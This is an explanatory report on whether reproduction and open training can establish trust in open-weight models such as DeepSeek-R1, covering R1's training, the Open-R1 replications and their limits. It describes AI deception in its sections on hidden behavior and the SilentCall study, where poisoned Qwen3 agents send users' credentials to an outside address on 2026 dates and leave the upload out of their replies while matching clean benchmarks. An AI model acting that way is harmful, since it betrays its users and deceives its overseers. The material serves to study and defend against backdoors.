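# Can reproduction and open training establish trust in open-weight models?

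## What can and cannot be checked about a downloaded model?

An open-weight model is an artificial-intelligence model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The download contains the model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine its output. Hall (2026) points out in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that developers don't usually publish the training data or the code. Users therefore cannot see what went into the model, or whether somebody built in behavior that they would object to.

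Chinese companies make many of the most used open-weight models. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion cumulative downloads of the country's open models, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), though one user can download the same model many times. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers send requests to many companies' models, Chinese models processed 111 of 210 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the week to November 22, 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That is about 53%. The count includes Chinese models whether or not their weights are public, but Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the platform's ten most-used models in August were both Chinese and open-weight. Some of the work is sensitive. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face,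 a website where developers share models, the company investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because American commercial models had refused to analyze some of the malicious code.

### Weights and how they come about

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text as tokens, applies many layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The weights are the numbers the formula multiplies by. DeepSeek-R1, which the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion of them. No engineer chose any of these weights by hand, and nobody can reconstruct the full list of texts used in training from them.

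Training usually starts with the model's weights set to random numbers. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of an existing text, and an algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct token more probable. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base, the model from which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the R1 technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Supervised fine-tuning uses the same procedure on a much smaller set of prompts paired with the answers the developer wants.

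In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a scoring rule grades them. For each question DeepSeek sampled 16 answers. On a mathematics problem an answer earned 1 for a final result that matched the reference and 0 otherwise (a second reward, for format, can be left aside here). The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each score r with the rest of its group:

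A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. DeepSeek trained a sister model, R1-Zero, from V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it generates itself, so a list of the questions is not a full record of the training data.

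R1 went through more stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand worked examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a mixture of reasoning and other data, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. It then made six smaller models by distillation, which means it trained each one (the student) on the outputs of R1 (the teacher).

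Verifying any of this involves a few more terms. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. It fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights, the order of the data and the sampled answers. A run with another seed ends in different weights, even if the two models perform about equally well. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Quantization means rounding the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and about 336 at half a byte. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and for the hash functions in standard use, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one.

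### What DeepSeek released with R1

DeepSeek (2025) published R1 on January 20, 2025, under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model and train others on its outputs. The download consisted of the final weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models. The weights of V3-Base were also public. A technical report described the training stages, the algorithm and many of the settings. DeepSeek's announcement called the release a "fully open-source model".

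OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in a register that grades the openness of AI models, found no code in the R1 repository and no documentation of the pretraining data beyond its size and two main languages. Within about a week of R1's release, Hugging Face had begun Open-R1, a project to rebuild what Hugging Face's *Open-R1* calls "the missing pieces": the training pipeline and the synthetic data (model-written text for training).

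DeepSeek has since filled in some of the gaps. In September 2025 *Nature* published Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with samples of the data. The revised technical report gives counts for the reinforcement-learning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic and 66,000 general ones. Counts and samples still give outsiders far less to check than the full dataset would. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives the company zero on each of the first ten questions, which concern how it acquired its data, from whom and on what terms. The report also quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained V3-Base exclusively on web pages and e-books and, on a general policy page, that it also obtains proprietary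 datasets under contract. These statements seem to conflict. They may refer to different models or stages, but an outsider cannot tell from what DeepSeek has published.

The intermediate models are missing as well. Guo and colleagues report test scores for three checkpoints between V3-Base and R1, called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, but do not list the checkpoints among the items they released. On AIME 2024, Dev1 scored 59.0%, Dev2 74.0%, Dev3 78.1% and the final R1 79.8%, so most of the gain over Dev1 came with the first round of reinforcement learning. If researchers had the checkpoints, they could compare them in the same way to look for the stage at which a political refusal, or some stranger behavior, first appeared.

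### Hidden behavior and who could plant it

Hidden behavior is behavior that a model's weights produce under some conditions and that nobody has told its users about. Different forms of it need quite different checks.

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only in the presence of a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes it as a rule under which the model follows a malicious policy when the trigger condition T equals 1 and a benign policy when T equals 0. Whoever plants the backdoor wants the malicious policy to work reliably, the benign policy to look normal, and accidental activation to be rare. The trigger may be an odd string of characters, a combination of two or three ordinary technical terms, a date, a language, a political context, or the name of a software tool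 the model has access to. A coding model might write faulty programs only for the staff of one company.

A systematic slant affects every answer on some subject, without a trigger. For example, a model might recommend one country's suppliers more often than their quality warrants, though each answer looks plausible when read alone. A developer could introduce a slant without changing the pretraining data. In the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage, part of the reward came from other models that graded its answers. DeepSeek had trained one of these graders on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under the company's guidelines. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek used this grader to introduce a slant, but a developer could do so by writing the slant into such guidelines.

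Censorship is easy to see. If a model refuses to discuss a massacre or recites an official position on it, a user can find this out in a minute by asking. Some cases are closer to slant, where the model answers fluently but leaves something out.

The developer has the best opportunity to plant any of these, since it controls the data, the rewards, the checkpoints and the evaluation. But outsiders can also do it by poisoning the training data, which means placing examples in it to plant a behavior. A lab that trains on the open web trains on text that strangers wrote, and DeepSeek's own account shows how easily such text gets in. The company noticed that some of the pages it had collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and it concedes in *DeepSeek-R1* that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. People who redistribute the files have an opportunity too. They quantize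 popular models, fine-tune them or merge them with others, then upload the result under a similar name, and any of them could tamper with the weights in the process.

Matsuoka insists that a model's national origin is not evidence of a backdoor, and that experiments in which researchers poison their own models do not show that any vendor has done so. He also distinguishes backdoors from the privacy risk of online services, since a company that hosts a model can keep users' prompts whatever the weights contain. Weights on a computer with no network connection cannot send data anywhere, however they were trained. Planted behavior does its damage when someone installs code the model wrote or follows its advice, or when a software agent carries out its commands with the owner's passwords.

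### Identity, origin and benignity

Someone who vouches for a downloaded model may be making any of three claims. Identity is the claim that these are the files the lab released. Origin is the claim that the weights came from a stated dataset and program. Benignity is the claim that the weights contain no planted behavior.

A user can easily check that a downloaded model is the file the lab released by computing its hash and comparing it with the one the lab published. The user must get the published hash through a channel that the redistributor does not control. A match rules out tampering after release but not before, because a lab that had planted a backdoor would publish the hash of the backdoored file. The check also fails for a quantized copy, harmless or not, because rounding changes nearly every number in the file. A cautious user has to download the original, verify it and quantize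 it themselves.

Origin is much harder to establish, and nobody outside DeepSeek has the materials to try for R1. Even a perfect demonstration of origin would not show that the model is benign. If an outsider poisoned a web page and the lab collected it, a truthful and complete statement of the training data would include the poisoned page. Somebody would still have to find it, and a person reading 250 tokens a minute without sleep would need more than 100,000 years to read 14.8 trillion tokens. Knowing the origin does make the search easier, because people and programs can look for suspicious text in a dataset far more easily than for suspicious numbers among 671 billion weights.

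Failing a check of origin or identity doesn't show that a model is harmful, either. A model may be harmless even if nobody can show where it came from, and a file that fails the identity check may be a legitimate conversion of the original.

The remedies that developers and researchers have proposed address different claims, and people often assume that one remedy establishes what only another can. Open-R1 tests whether R1's training recipe works, not whether R1's own weights came from that recipe. Perplexity tried to make the model itself benign by re-training R1 to remove censorship, and released the result as R1 1776, but this did not address the origin of R1's weights. Developers of fully open models publish their data and code along with the weights, which gives outsiders something to check a claim about origin against.

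### Why passing tests does not settle benignity

The obvious shortcut is to ignore the model's history and test what it does. Testing does give a real guarantee, and simple arithmetic shows how far it extends. Suppose a model gives a bad answer to a random prompt of some kind with probability p. The chance that n independent tests all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the highest rate that remains credible at 95% confidence is the one that would have produced such a clean record 5% of the time:

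(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003

That is 3 in 10,000, and in general the bound after n clean passes is about 3/n. This is useful for everyday errors, but even after 10,000 clean passes it still allows for 300 bad answers in a million prompts of the same kind.

Such methods can detect slant. Suppose an even-handed model would recommend a certain supplier in half of all cases and a slanted one does so in 60%. With 400 questions, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a ten-point shift is easy to detect. But testers need a standard of even-handedness to compare with, and they may not agree on one for a territorial dispute or a contested piece of history. They also have to think of testing the relevant subject, because they can't rule out a slant about suppliers by asking ten thousand questions about algebra.

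The bound on the failure rate doesn't rule out a backdoor, because it holds only for prompts drawn the same way as the tests. If a trigger phrase appears in one ordinary prompt in a billion, the chance that 10,000 random tests include it is about 1 in 100,000. Testers would need about 3 billion prompts to have a 95% chance of including it at least once, while an attacker who knows the phrase can trigger the backdoor with a single prompt. A model can therefore fail on every input that matters to an attacker and still have a measured failure rate of zero in tests that were run honestly.

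Testers also cannot find a backdoor by trying every possible trigger. A trigger of three words in a fixed order, from a vocabulary of 50,000, allows 125 trillion combinations. Testing each one in a single context would take about four years at a million tests a second. Matsuoka adds that a trigger may lie outside the prompt, in a retrieved web page, an agent's permissions or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. A model that passes every test in a chat window may therefore behave differently once a company connects it to email. Testers can improve their odds by guessing likely triggers, such as dates, company names or political terms, but the person who planted the backdoor can read the public test sets and choose a trigger that none of them contains.

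## What did Open-R1 and similar projects reproduce?

Engineers can check a lab's account of its model by replication, which means following the published recipe and seeing whether they get a similar result. They train again on new data, often with a smaller model, so they end up with different weights. The best-known attempt to replicate R1 is Open-R1, which has finished one of its three planned steps.

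### Why Hugging Face began Open-R1

Hugging Face announced Open-R1 on January 28, 2025, eight days after R1's release. The engineers did not know how DeepSeek had collected its reasoning data, which settings worked best for models of different sizes, or how much data and computing power a given result required. They wanted to rebuild what DeepSeek had left out and "validate its claims". Elie Bakouch, one of the engineers, complained of "no open dataset, experiment details, or intermediate models" in a TechCrunch interview reprinted in Kowatek's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025).

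According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model* (2025), the Open-R1 team planned to finish its reproduction within a few weeks on a cluster of 768 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told the site that this would be hard without DeepSeek's datasets. A reader of the project's launch post asked whether anyone had requested them from DeepSeek. One of the post's authors replied that DeepSeek had never released the code or data behind its language models, so the team would have to make "best guess estimates".

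The plan had three steps:

1. Have R1 write out solutions to many problems and train small models on them, as DeepSeek had done for its six distilled models.
2. Repeat the pure reinforcement learning that turned V3-Base into R1-Zero, which would require new sets of questions.
3. Take a base model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to a finished reasoning model.

Only steps 2 and 3 concern how DeepSeek made R1. Step 1 uses the finished R1 as a teacher, and it would work just as well if DeepSeek's account of R1's training were false.

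### Distilling R1 a second time

DeepSeek trained its distilled models on about 800,000 examples, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the replications. Some 600,000 were reasoning problems, and the rest were tasks such as writing and role-play. DeepSeek did not publish the examples, so the Open-R1 team had to make its own.

The Hugging Face team began with mathematics and released the dataset OpenR1-Math-220k in February 2025. They had R1 write at least two solutions to each of 400,000 problems from NuminaMath 1.5, a public collection, for about 800,000 solutions in all. Each solution includes a reasoning trace, the working that the model writes out before its final answer. The team used 512 H100 chips, and after a change of software each chip produced 25 solutions an hour. At that rate, 800,000 solutions take 32,000 chip-hours, or a little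 over two and a half days on all 512 chips.

A program called Math Verify then compared R1's final answers with the reference answers and found at least one correct solution for 55% of the problems. Because some reference answers were missing or in a form the program could not read, the team had another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judge some of the rejected solutions. This recovered 28,000 more problems. Both checks covered only the final answer, not the reasoning before it, which ran past 8,000 tokens for about a quarter of the problems.

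Filtering out wrong answers mattered less than one might expect. In a later experiment, Hugging Face trained one model on 200,000 unfiltered samples and others on filtered subsets. Early in training, the model trained on the most strictly filtered subset scored 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while the model trained on unfiltered samples scored 61%. The gap shrank with more training, even though the unfiltered samples included wrong solutions. A student model probably learns a way of working through problems as well as the answers.

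In March 2025 the team added CodeForces-CoTs, a dataset of nearly 100,000 solutions that R1 had written to about 10,000 problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. The team trained two coding models from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, on these solutions to produce OlympicCoder-7B and OlympicCoder-32B, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. The larger model scored higher than R1 on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem.

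R1's solutions to seven CodeForces problems passed every publicly available test, but all seven failed the full tests when the team submitted them to the site. Anyone who uses the public tests as a reward in reinforcement learning will therefore sometimes reward broken programs. The team also found signs that training on a narrow subject had left much of the earlier behavior in place. Its fine-tuned models reasoned at length about programming but answered a question about the capital of Switzerland just as the original Qwen model would have. They reasoned about such questions only if the team began the answer with the marker that opens a reasoning trace.

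The project finished step 1 on May 26, 2025, with a dataset called Mixture-of-Thoughts and a model called OpenR1-Distill-7B. The dataset holds 350,000 traces by R1 in mathematics, programming and science. The model's page, Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, gives the settings (five passes through the data on eight chips, with a seed of 42) and links to the training logs. The team started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same base model that DeepSeek had used for its own 7-billion-parameter student. It then ran both students through the same tests:

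| Test | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

Open-R1's model is about as good as DeepSeek's, though DeepSeek's is clearly ahead on MATH-500. Open-R1 published the traces, code and settings, which were everything it had added itself. But it built on a base model from Alibaba and on traces written by R1, and it could not disclose how either of those models had been trained. If R1 has hidden behavior, its traces might pass some of it on to Open-R1's model.

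Other groups carried out the same step. A team called AM made 1.4 million examples, trained Qwen2.5-32B on them and scored 72.7 on AIME 2024, against the 72.6 that DeepSeek reports for its own distilled model of that size. Light-R1 reached 73.0 with fewer than 80,000 examples, though it started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. A project called S1k-1.1 scored 56.7 with only 1,000 examples. These results support DeepSeek's claim that R1's reasoning transfers cheaply to smaller models.

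These results are less independent of one another than they look. Zhang and colleagues traced the datasets' origins and found that many draw their problems from NuminaMath. They also cite the Light-R1 team's finding that some MATH-500 problems had leaked into several public training sets, including those from OpenThoughts and Open-R1. A model trained on a test problem can score well on it from memory.

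### Did DeepSeek report its scores honestly?

Hugging Face's Open-R1 team also ran the four tests in the table above on DeepSeek's six distilled models and compared the 24 scores with the published ones. This checks DeepSeek's measurements but not its training. On MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, every score came within 2.4 points of DeepSeek's figure. The gaps were larger on AIME 2024. For the 70-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek reports 70.0 and the team measured 63.0. For the 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek reports 55.5 and the team measured 50.8.

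AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and a model gives different answers each time it runs. With k answers to each of the 30 problems, the standard deviation of the average score is at most

0.5 / √(30k)

The standard deviation of an AIME score is 9.1 percentage points with one answer per problem, 4.6 with four and 1.1 with 64. Hugging Face used 64. DeepSeek's report states only that it used between 4 and 64, depending on the test. If DeepSeek used four on AIME, a gap of 7 points is about one and a half standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. If it used 64, the gap is more than four standard deviations, and chance is unlikely to explain it. Hugging Face puts all the differences at roughly one to three standard deviations and thinks the number of answers probably explains them. That is plausible, and the differences go both ways, with Hugging Face's score higher than DeepSeek's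 in 11 of the 24 comparisons and lower in 13. But DeepSeek could have resolved the question by reporting how many answers it used on each test.

In February 2025 the Open-R1 team announced that its first mathematics model matched DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, but its own table gave the model 36.7 on AIME 2024 and DeepSeek's student 43.3. Those scores equal 11 and 13 problems out of 30, which suggests one answer per problem, and a difference of two problems means very little. The team measured DeepSeek's student three times on this test and got 43.3, 50.8 and 51.3, so the 1.4-point lead that OpenR1-Distill-7B later had on AIME is no evidence that it is better. Its deficit on MATH-500 does look real, because its score of 89.0 is below all three scores the team measured for DeepSeek's student (91.6, 93.5 and 94.5).

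### How far Open-R1 got

Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, told Tech Brew in March 2025 that the team had set out to test whether DeepSeek's claims were true, and "Pretty quickly we saw that, yeah, they are true" (*What DeepSeek has meant for open model developers*, 2025). By then the team had distilled R1 and had a working version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning algorithm, but it had not yet produced its own counterpart to R1-Zero. Wolf's statement is fair for the claims about distillation, but it goes beyond what the project had shown about how DeepSeek trained R1.

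The later steps moved slowly. In February Lewis Tunstall, another Hugging Face researcher, expected a demonstration of the whole post-training method, from datasets to final models, within a few weeks, according to Meyer (2025), in *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner*. Tunstall said the next question would be how easily the recipe scaled up to V3. In March the team believed it had the main pieces for steps 1 and 2 and planned to apply GRPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In its log for April 1, Hugging Face's *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1* (2025), the team reported "a serious bug" in the program that scored answers for correctness. The program could not read some answers unless the model had written them in LaTeX, a notation for mathematics. Such a bug harms training directly, because a right answer that scores 0 becomes less probable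 whenever another answer in its group scores 1.

The project published something toward step 2, since Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Math* (2025) lists a collection named "Open R1-Zero Math" among its releases. But as of May 2026, the newest entry in the repository's news was from May 2025, and it marked only step 1 as complete.

### Reinforcement learning in other groups

Other groups started with the reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues compare 15 models from such projects with R1 and R1-Zero. The table shows five of the 15 that, like R1-Zero, began from a base model rather than one already trained on R1's outputs.

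| Model | Starting model | Training questions | Algorithm | What the reward measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (DeepSeek) | V3-Base, 671B | undisclosed at the time | GRPO | accuracy, format |
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | not stated | PPO | accuracy, format |
| SimpleRL-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 | PPO | accuracy, format |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 | PPO | accuracy |
| DAPO (ByteDance) | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | DAPO | accuracy, length |
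| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero (Xiaomi) | MiMo-7B | 130,000 | GRPO | accuracy |

Reproduction projects confirmed the central claim that reinforcement learning with a simple check on the final answer makes a base model better at reasoning, without worked examples to imitate. Zhang and colleagues cite the Open-Reasoner-Zero and Kimi teams, alongside DeepSeek, as finding that accuracy rises steadily in large runs while the model's reasoning grows longer. The effect also appears at very small scale. One developer applied GRPO to a Qwen base model with half a billion parameters, and it scored about 51% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Hugging Face notes that this is ten points higher than Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

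Some details of DeepSeek's recipe turned out to be optional. Three of the five models used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than DeepSeek's GRPO. PPO trains a second language model, the critic, to estimate how good an answer is likely to be, which takes extra computation that GRPO avoids. Both algorithms work, and training also works without the reward for format, which Open-Reasoner-Zero and MiMo left out.

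ByteDance's DAPO changes a limit that PPO places on training updates. Let r be the probability of a token under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the answer. PPO normally stops rewarding an update once r leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. DAPO sets ε to 0.2 for the lower limit and 0.28 for the upper one, so a token's probability can rise by 28% before the limit applies but fall by only 20%. It also penalizes overlong answers. The Open-R1 team put both ideas on its list of experiments in April.

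Researchers have found less support for DeepSeek's account of why the method works. DeepSeek described R1-Zero learning to stop and reconsider its reasoning, with an "aha moment" in the middle of training. Researchers at Sea AI Lab easily prompted base models to reflect on their answers before any reinforcement learning. The behavior may therefore come largely from pretraining, with reinforcement learning making it more frequent.

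The choice of base model matters for this reason, but the replications varied it very little. Ten of the 15 models in the survey started from Qwen, four started from models already trained on R1's traces, and only Xiaomi used its own base. The evidence about other families was mixed in early 2025. Tunstall told Meyer that one could take a model like Meta's Llama and teach it mathematics "almost from scratch". Four days after Meyer's article appeared, Hugging Face wrote in a project update that people had not yet obtained similar gains with Llama 3. One possible reason it gave was that the pretraining data of some base models already included instructions and answers.

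Replication at this scale soon became cheap. By February 2025, a company called Unsloth had reduced GRPO's memory needs enough to train models of up to 15 billion parameters in 15 gigabytes, which Google offered free on Colab. The larger projects also saved work by sharing data. StepFun's *Open Reasoner Zero 7B* (2025) lists 57,000 training examples for the original release. The survey's figure of 129,000 includes another 72,000, mainly from OpenR1-Math-220k.

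### What DeepSeek disclosed later

The early replicators had to guess how many questions DeepSeek had used, and public datasets for reinforcement learning in mathematics ranged from about 1,000 problems to 773,000. DeepSeek later gave the numbers in its revised technical report and released samples of the data with its 2025 paper in *Nature*. The report lists 26,000 mathematics questions. DAPO used 17,000 and DeepScaleR, another replication, used 40,000, so the replicators had been working at about the right scale.

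The revised report also shows where the replications were narrow. Of DeepSeek's 146,000 questions for reinforcement learning, 66,000 were general ones, whose final answers a program can't easily check. The models in the table were trained mainly on mathematics, where a program can check them. They therefore provide little evidence about the last stage of R1's training, which used model graders that could introduce slant. A team that attempted step 3 could compare its own model after each stage with the scores DeepSeek published for its intermediate checkpoints, but it would still have to choose most of the questions itself.

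### The full-size model

Open-R1 has not reproduced the 671-billion-parameter R1, and no project in the survey had done so by May 2025. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the largest model trained with reinforcement learning has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size. The largest trained by distillation, AM's, has 72 billion.

A team could try to reproduce the full R1 model in two ways. It could download V3-Base and repeat only the later stages, which would test the part of the recipe that was new in R1, but the resulting model would inherit whatever DeepSeek's pretraining had put into V3-Base. Or it could start from random weights, which would require far more computing power and a substitute for DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens of undisclosed text. Tunstall told Meyer that Open-R1 might eventually look at pretraining, but the project concentrated on the later stages because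 Hugging Face already hosted nearly a million pretrained models. Even a successful full-size replication would produce a second model made in a similar way, and someone would still have to show what it implied about R1.

### What AI agents changed by 2026

Open-R1 needed engineers to write training scripts, find bugs and run dozens of comparisons. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, now do much of this work. From July 15 to August 2, 2026, Hugging Face and the research site AlphaXiv invited people to have their agents reproduce papers accepted at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced in full. The agents falsified or disputed at least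 one claim in 23% of the papers.

The organizers spent little on computing. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of credit to each of the first 750 participants who applied, at most $15,000 in total, or less than $7 per paper. These figures exclude what participants paid for their agents and any computers of their own. Low budgets also affected the results, and Abid attributes many of the inconclusive cases to small-scale tests or to missing code and data. Independent teams reached conflicting verdicts on 242 papers, and human reviewers rejected some of the supposed refutations.

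Agents can also compare a paper with its code, which costs much less than training a model. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent do this for 100 of the conference's papers. It found code for 87 of them and reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and differences between what a paper described and what its code did. Researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged only 1.7% to be incorrect. Only 8% of the papers had code that the agent could locate for every result it traced. This matters for R1 because its replicators had only a written description to follow, and such descriptions are often wrong in the details.

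An agent's replication of a study can vary from run to run. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had an agent record evidence for each claim it tried to reproduce. The agent matched all 158 of its targets across 12 runs on four papers, according to *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a summary of the work, but the runs differed in how they divided a paper into targets and how closely they matched its numbers. An agent can write the pipeline for step 3 in a fraction of the time the Open-R1 team needed, but the largest obstacles to reproducing a model like R1 remain, because running the pipeline takes hundreds of chips and DeepSeek never published the training data.

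## Does reproducing the recipe verify the released weights?

Someone who reads that other teams have reproduced R1's training may feel safer about running R1. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. DeepSeek published the recipe for R1.
2. Other teams followed it.
3. Their models score about as well as DeepSeek's models of the same size.
4. So R1's weights contain only what the recipe puts there.

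The first three statements are close enough to true, although the other teams used smaller models and their own data. The fourth doesn't follow from them. The replications show that the recipe is enough to produce a model that reasons well, but not that DeepSeek did nothing else, because a team can train its own model without examining the one DeepSeek released.

### One recipe, many possible weights

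A recipe lists stages, kinds of data, algorithms and settings, but not every example. DeepSeek could have added a thousand examples of a different kind to the unpublished dataset it used to train its distilled models, and its description of the stages would still be accurate. Nothing suggests that it did, but if it had, the replications would have produced the same results.

Even a complete dataset would not determine the weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained two models of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo design on the same public dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Their test comparing the two sets of weights found no sign that the models were related.

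The random seed can strongly affect how reliably a backdoor works. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a model four times on the same poisoned data, with a different seed each time. The backdoor worked on 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1% of the prompts meant to trigger it, though all four runs fitted their training data almost equally well. A team that unknowingly trained on the same poisoned dataset as the original model could therefore get a model whose backdoor usually fails, even if the original's works almost every time.

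### A backdoor that benchmarks missed

*SilentCall*, published in September 2026, also shows that similar scores prove little. The researchers, at the company Armada, trained two of Alibaba's open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, as software agents, which carry out a user's request by issuing commands known as tool calls. The training data came from about 9,000 conversations that a language model had written about programming tasks. Each conversation yielded a clean example, dated before 2026, and a poisoned one that was identical except for a 2026 date and one extra command, which sent the user's credentials to an outside address.

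The finished agents behaved normally when the date in their instructions was earlier than 2026, issuing the extra command on at most 0.6% of requests. Once the date reached 2026, they issued it on at least 99.6% of requests, and none of their replies to the user mentioned it. The original Qwen model, given the same command and its result, mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies, so the training taught the finished agents to leave it out.

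The backdoored 8-billion-parameter models averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original Qwen3-8B on 18 standard benchmarks. The smaller ones scored about six points below their original, but any fine-tuning can cause such a drop. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a clean twin at each size, using the same recipe without the poisoned examples. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the backdoored 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.6 and its clean twin 55.3. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the backdoored model did slightly better. Only BBQ, a test of social bias, showed a sizable gap (84.6 against 92.3). That gap nearly vanished at the smaller size, and the researchers could not rule out chance because they had only one clean twin per size.

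Planting the backdoor took few poisoned examples. In 161 further runs on the smaller model, it never took hold with fewer than 750 but commonly did with about 1,000 or more. Adding clean data did not prevent it, though the researchers never used more than about 3,200 clean examples, far fewer than a large lab would.

### What replication does to a 5% suspicion

Suppose a user thinks there is a 5% chance that a released model has a backdoor. (The figure is invented, since nobody knows how common backdoors are in released models.) Let B mean that the model has a backdoor and R that an outside team replicates its recipe successfully. Bayes' theorem gives the user's suspicion after a success:

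P(B | R) = 0.05 × P(R | B) / [0.05 × P(R | B) + 0.95 × P(R | not B)]

The outside team trains on its own data from its own starting point, so whatever the developer hid in its own file has no effect on the team's run. If replication succeeds 90% of the time in either case, the answer is

0.045 / (0.045 + 0.855) = 0.05

The user should be exactly as suspicious as before, because the 90% cancels out. The result would be the same at 60%, or if ten teams had succeeded instead of one.

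Successfully reproducing the recipe makes a backdoor less likely only if backdoored models are harder to reproduce than clean ones. That might be true if developers who plant backdoors also tend to misdescribe their training. If replication succeeded for 80% of backdoored models and 90% of clean ones, a success would lower the probability of a backdoor from 5% to 4.5%, and a failure would raise it to 9.5%. Even this small effect is doubtful, because a developer can plant a backdoor with extra data and still publish a recipe that works.

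To change the figure much, the user needs evidence that depends on the released weights themselves. This could come from a test that most backdoored models fail and most clean ones pass, or from an exact re-run of the training that produces an identical file.

### What replication is good for

Replication tests the developer's account of where a model's ability came from. If nobody else could get good reasoning from R1's recipe, outsiders would have to suspect some undisclosed ingredient, such as answers copied from a competitor's model. The replications make such an ingredient unnecessary to explain R1's reasoning, though they don't rule it out.

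A replica can also replace the original. A company that distrusts R1's weights can run a model whose later training it controls, so the contents of DeepSeek's file no longer matter. The company will probably lose some capability by using a smaller model, and the replica is independent of R1 only if it was not trained on R1's output.

Finally, a replica can serve as a clean reference for judging suspect weights. Only this use directly addresses whether the original has a backdoor, and researchers have begun to measure how well it works.

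### Comparing suspect weights with a clean twin

Fine-tuning always changes a model's weights, so an auditor learns nothing just from seeing that a model differs from its base. The auditor needs to know whether the changes are larger than clean training would explain, or of a different kind. A clean twin can show this if it was trained from the same base with the same recipe.

The *SilentCall* researchers tried this on their own models. They went through each model's weight matrices and took a random sample of 100,000 weights from each. They then measured how far the distribution of these values had moved from the base model's, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

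D = max over x of |F_tuned(x) − F_base(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of weights that are no larger than x. A model's drift is its largest D.

| Model | Drift of clean twin | Drift of backdoored model | Ratio | Ratio after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

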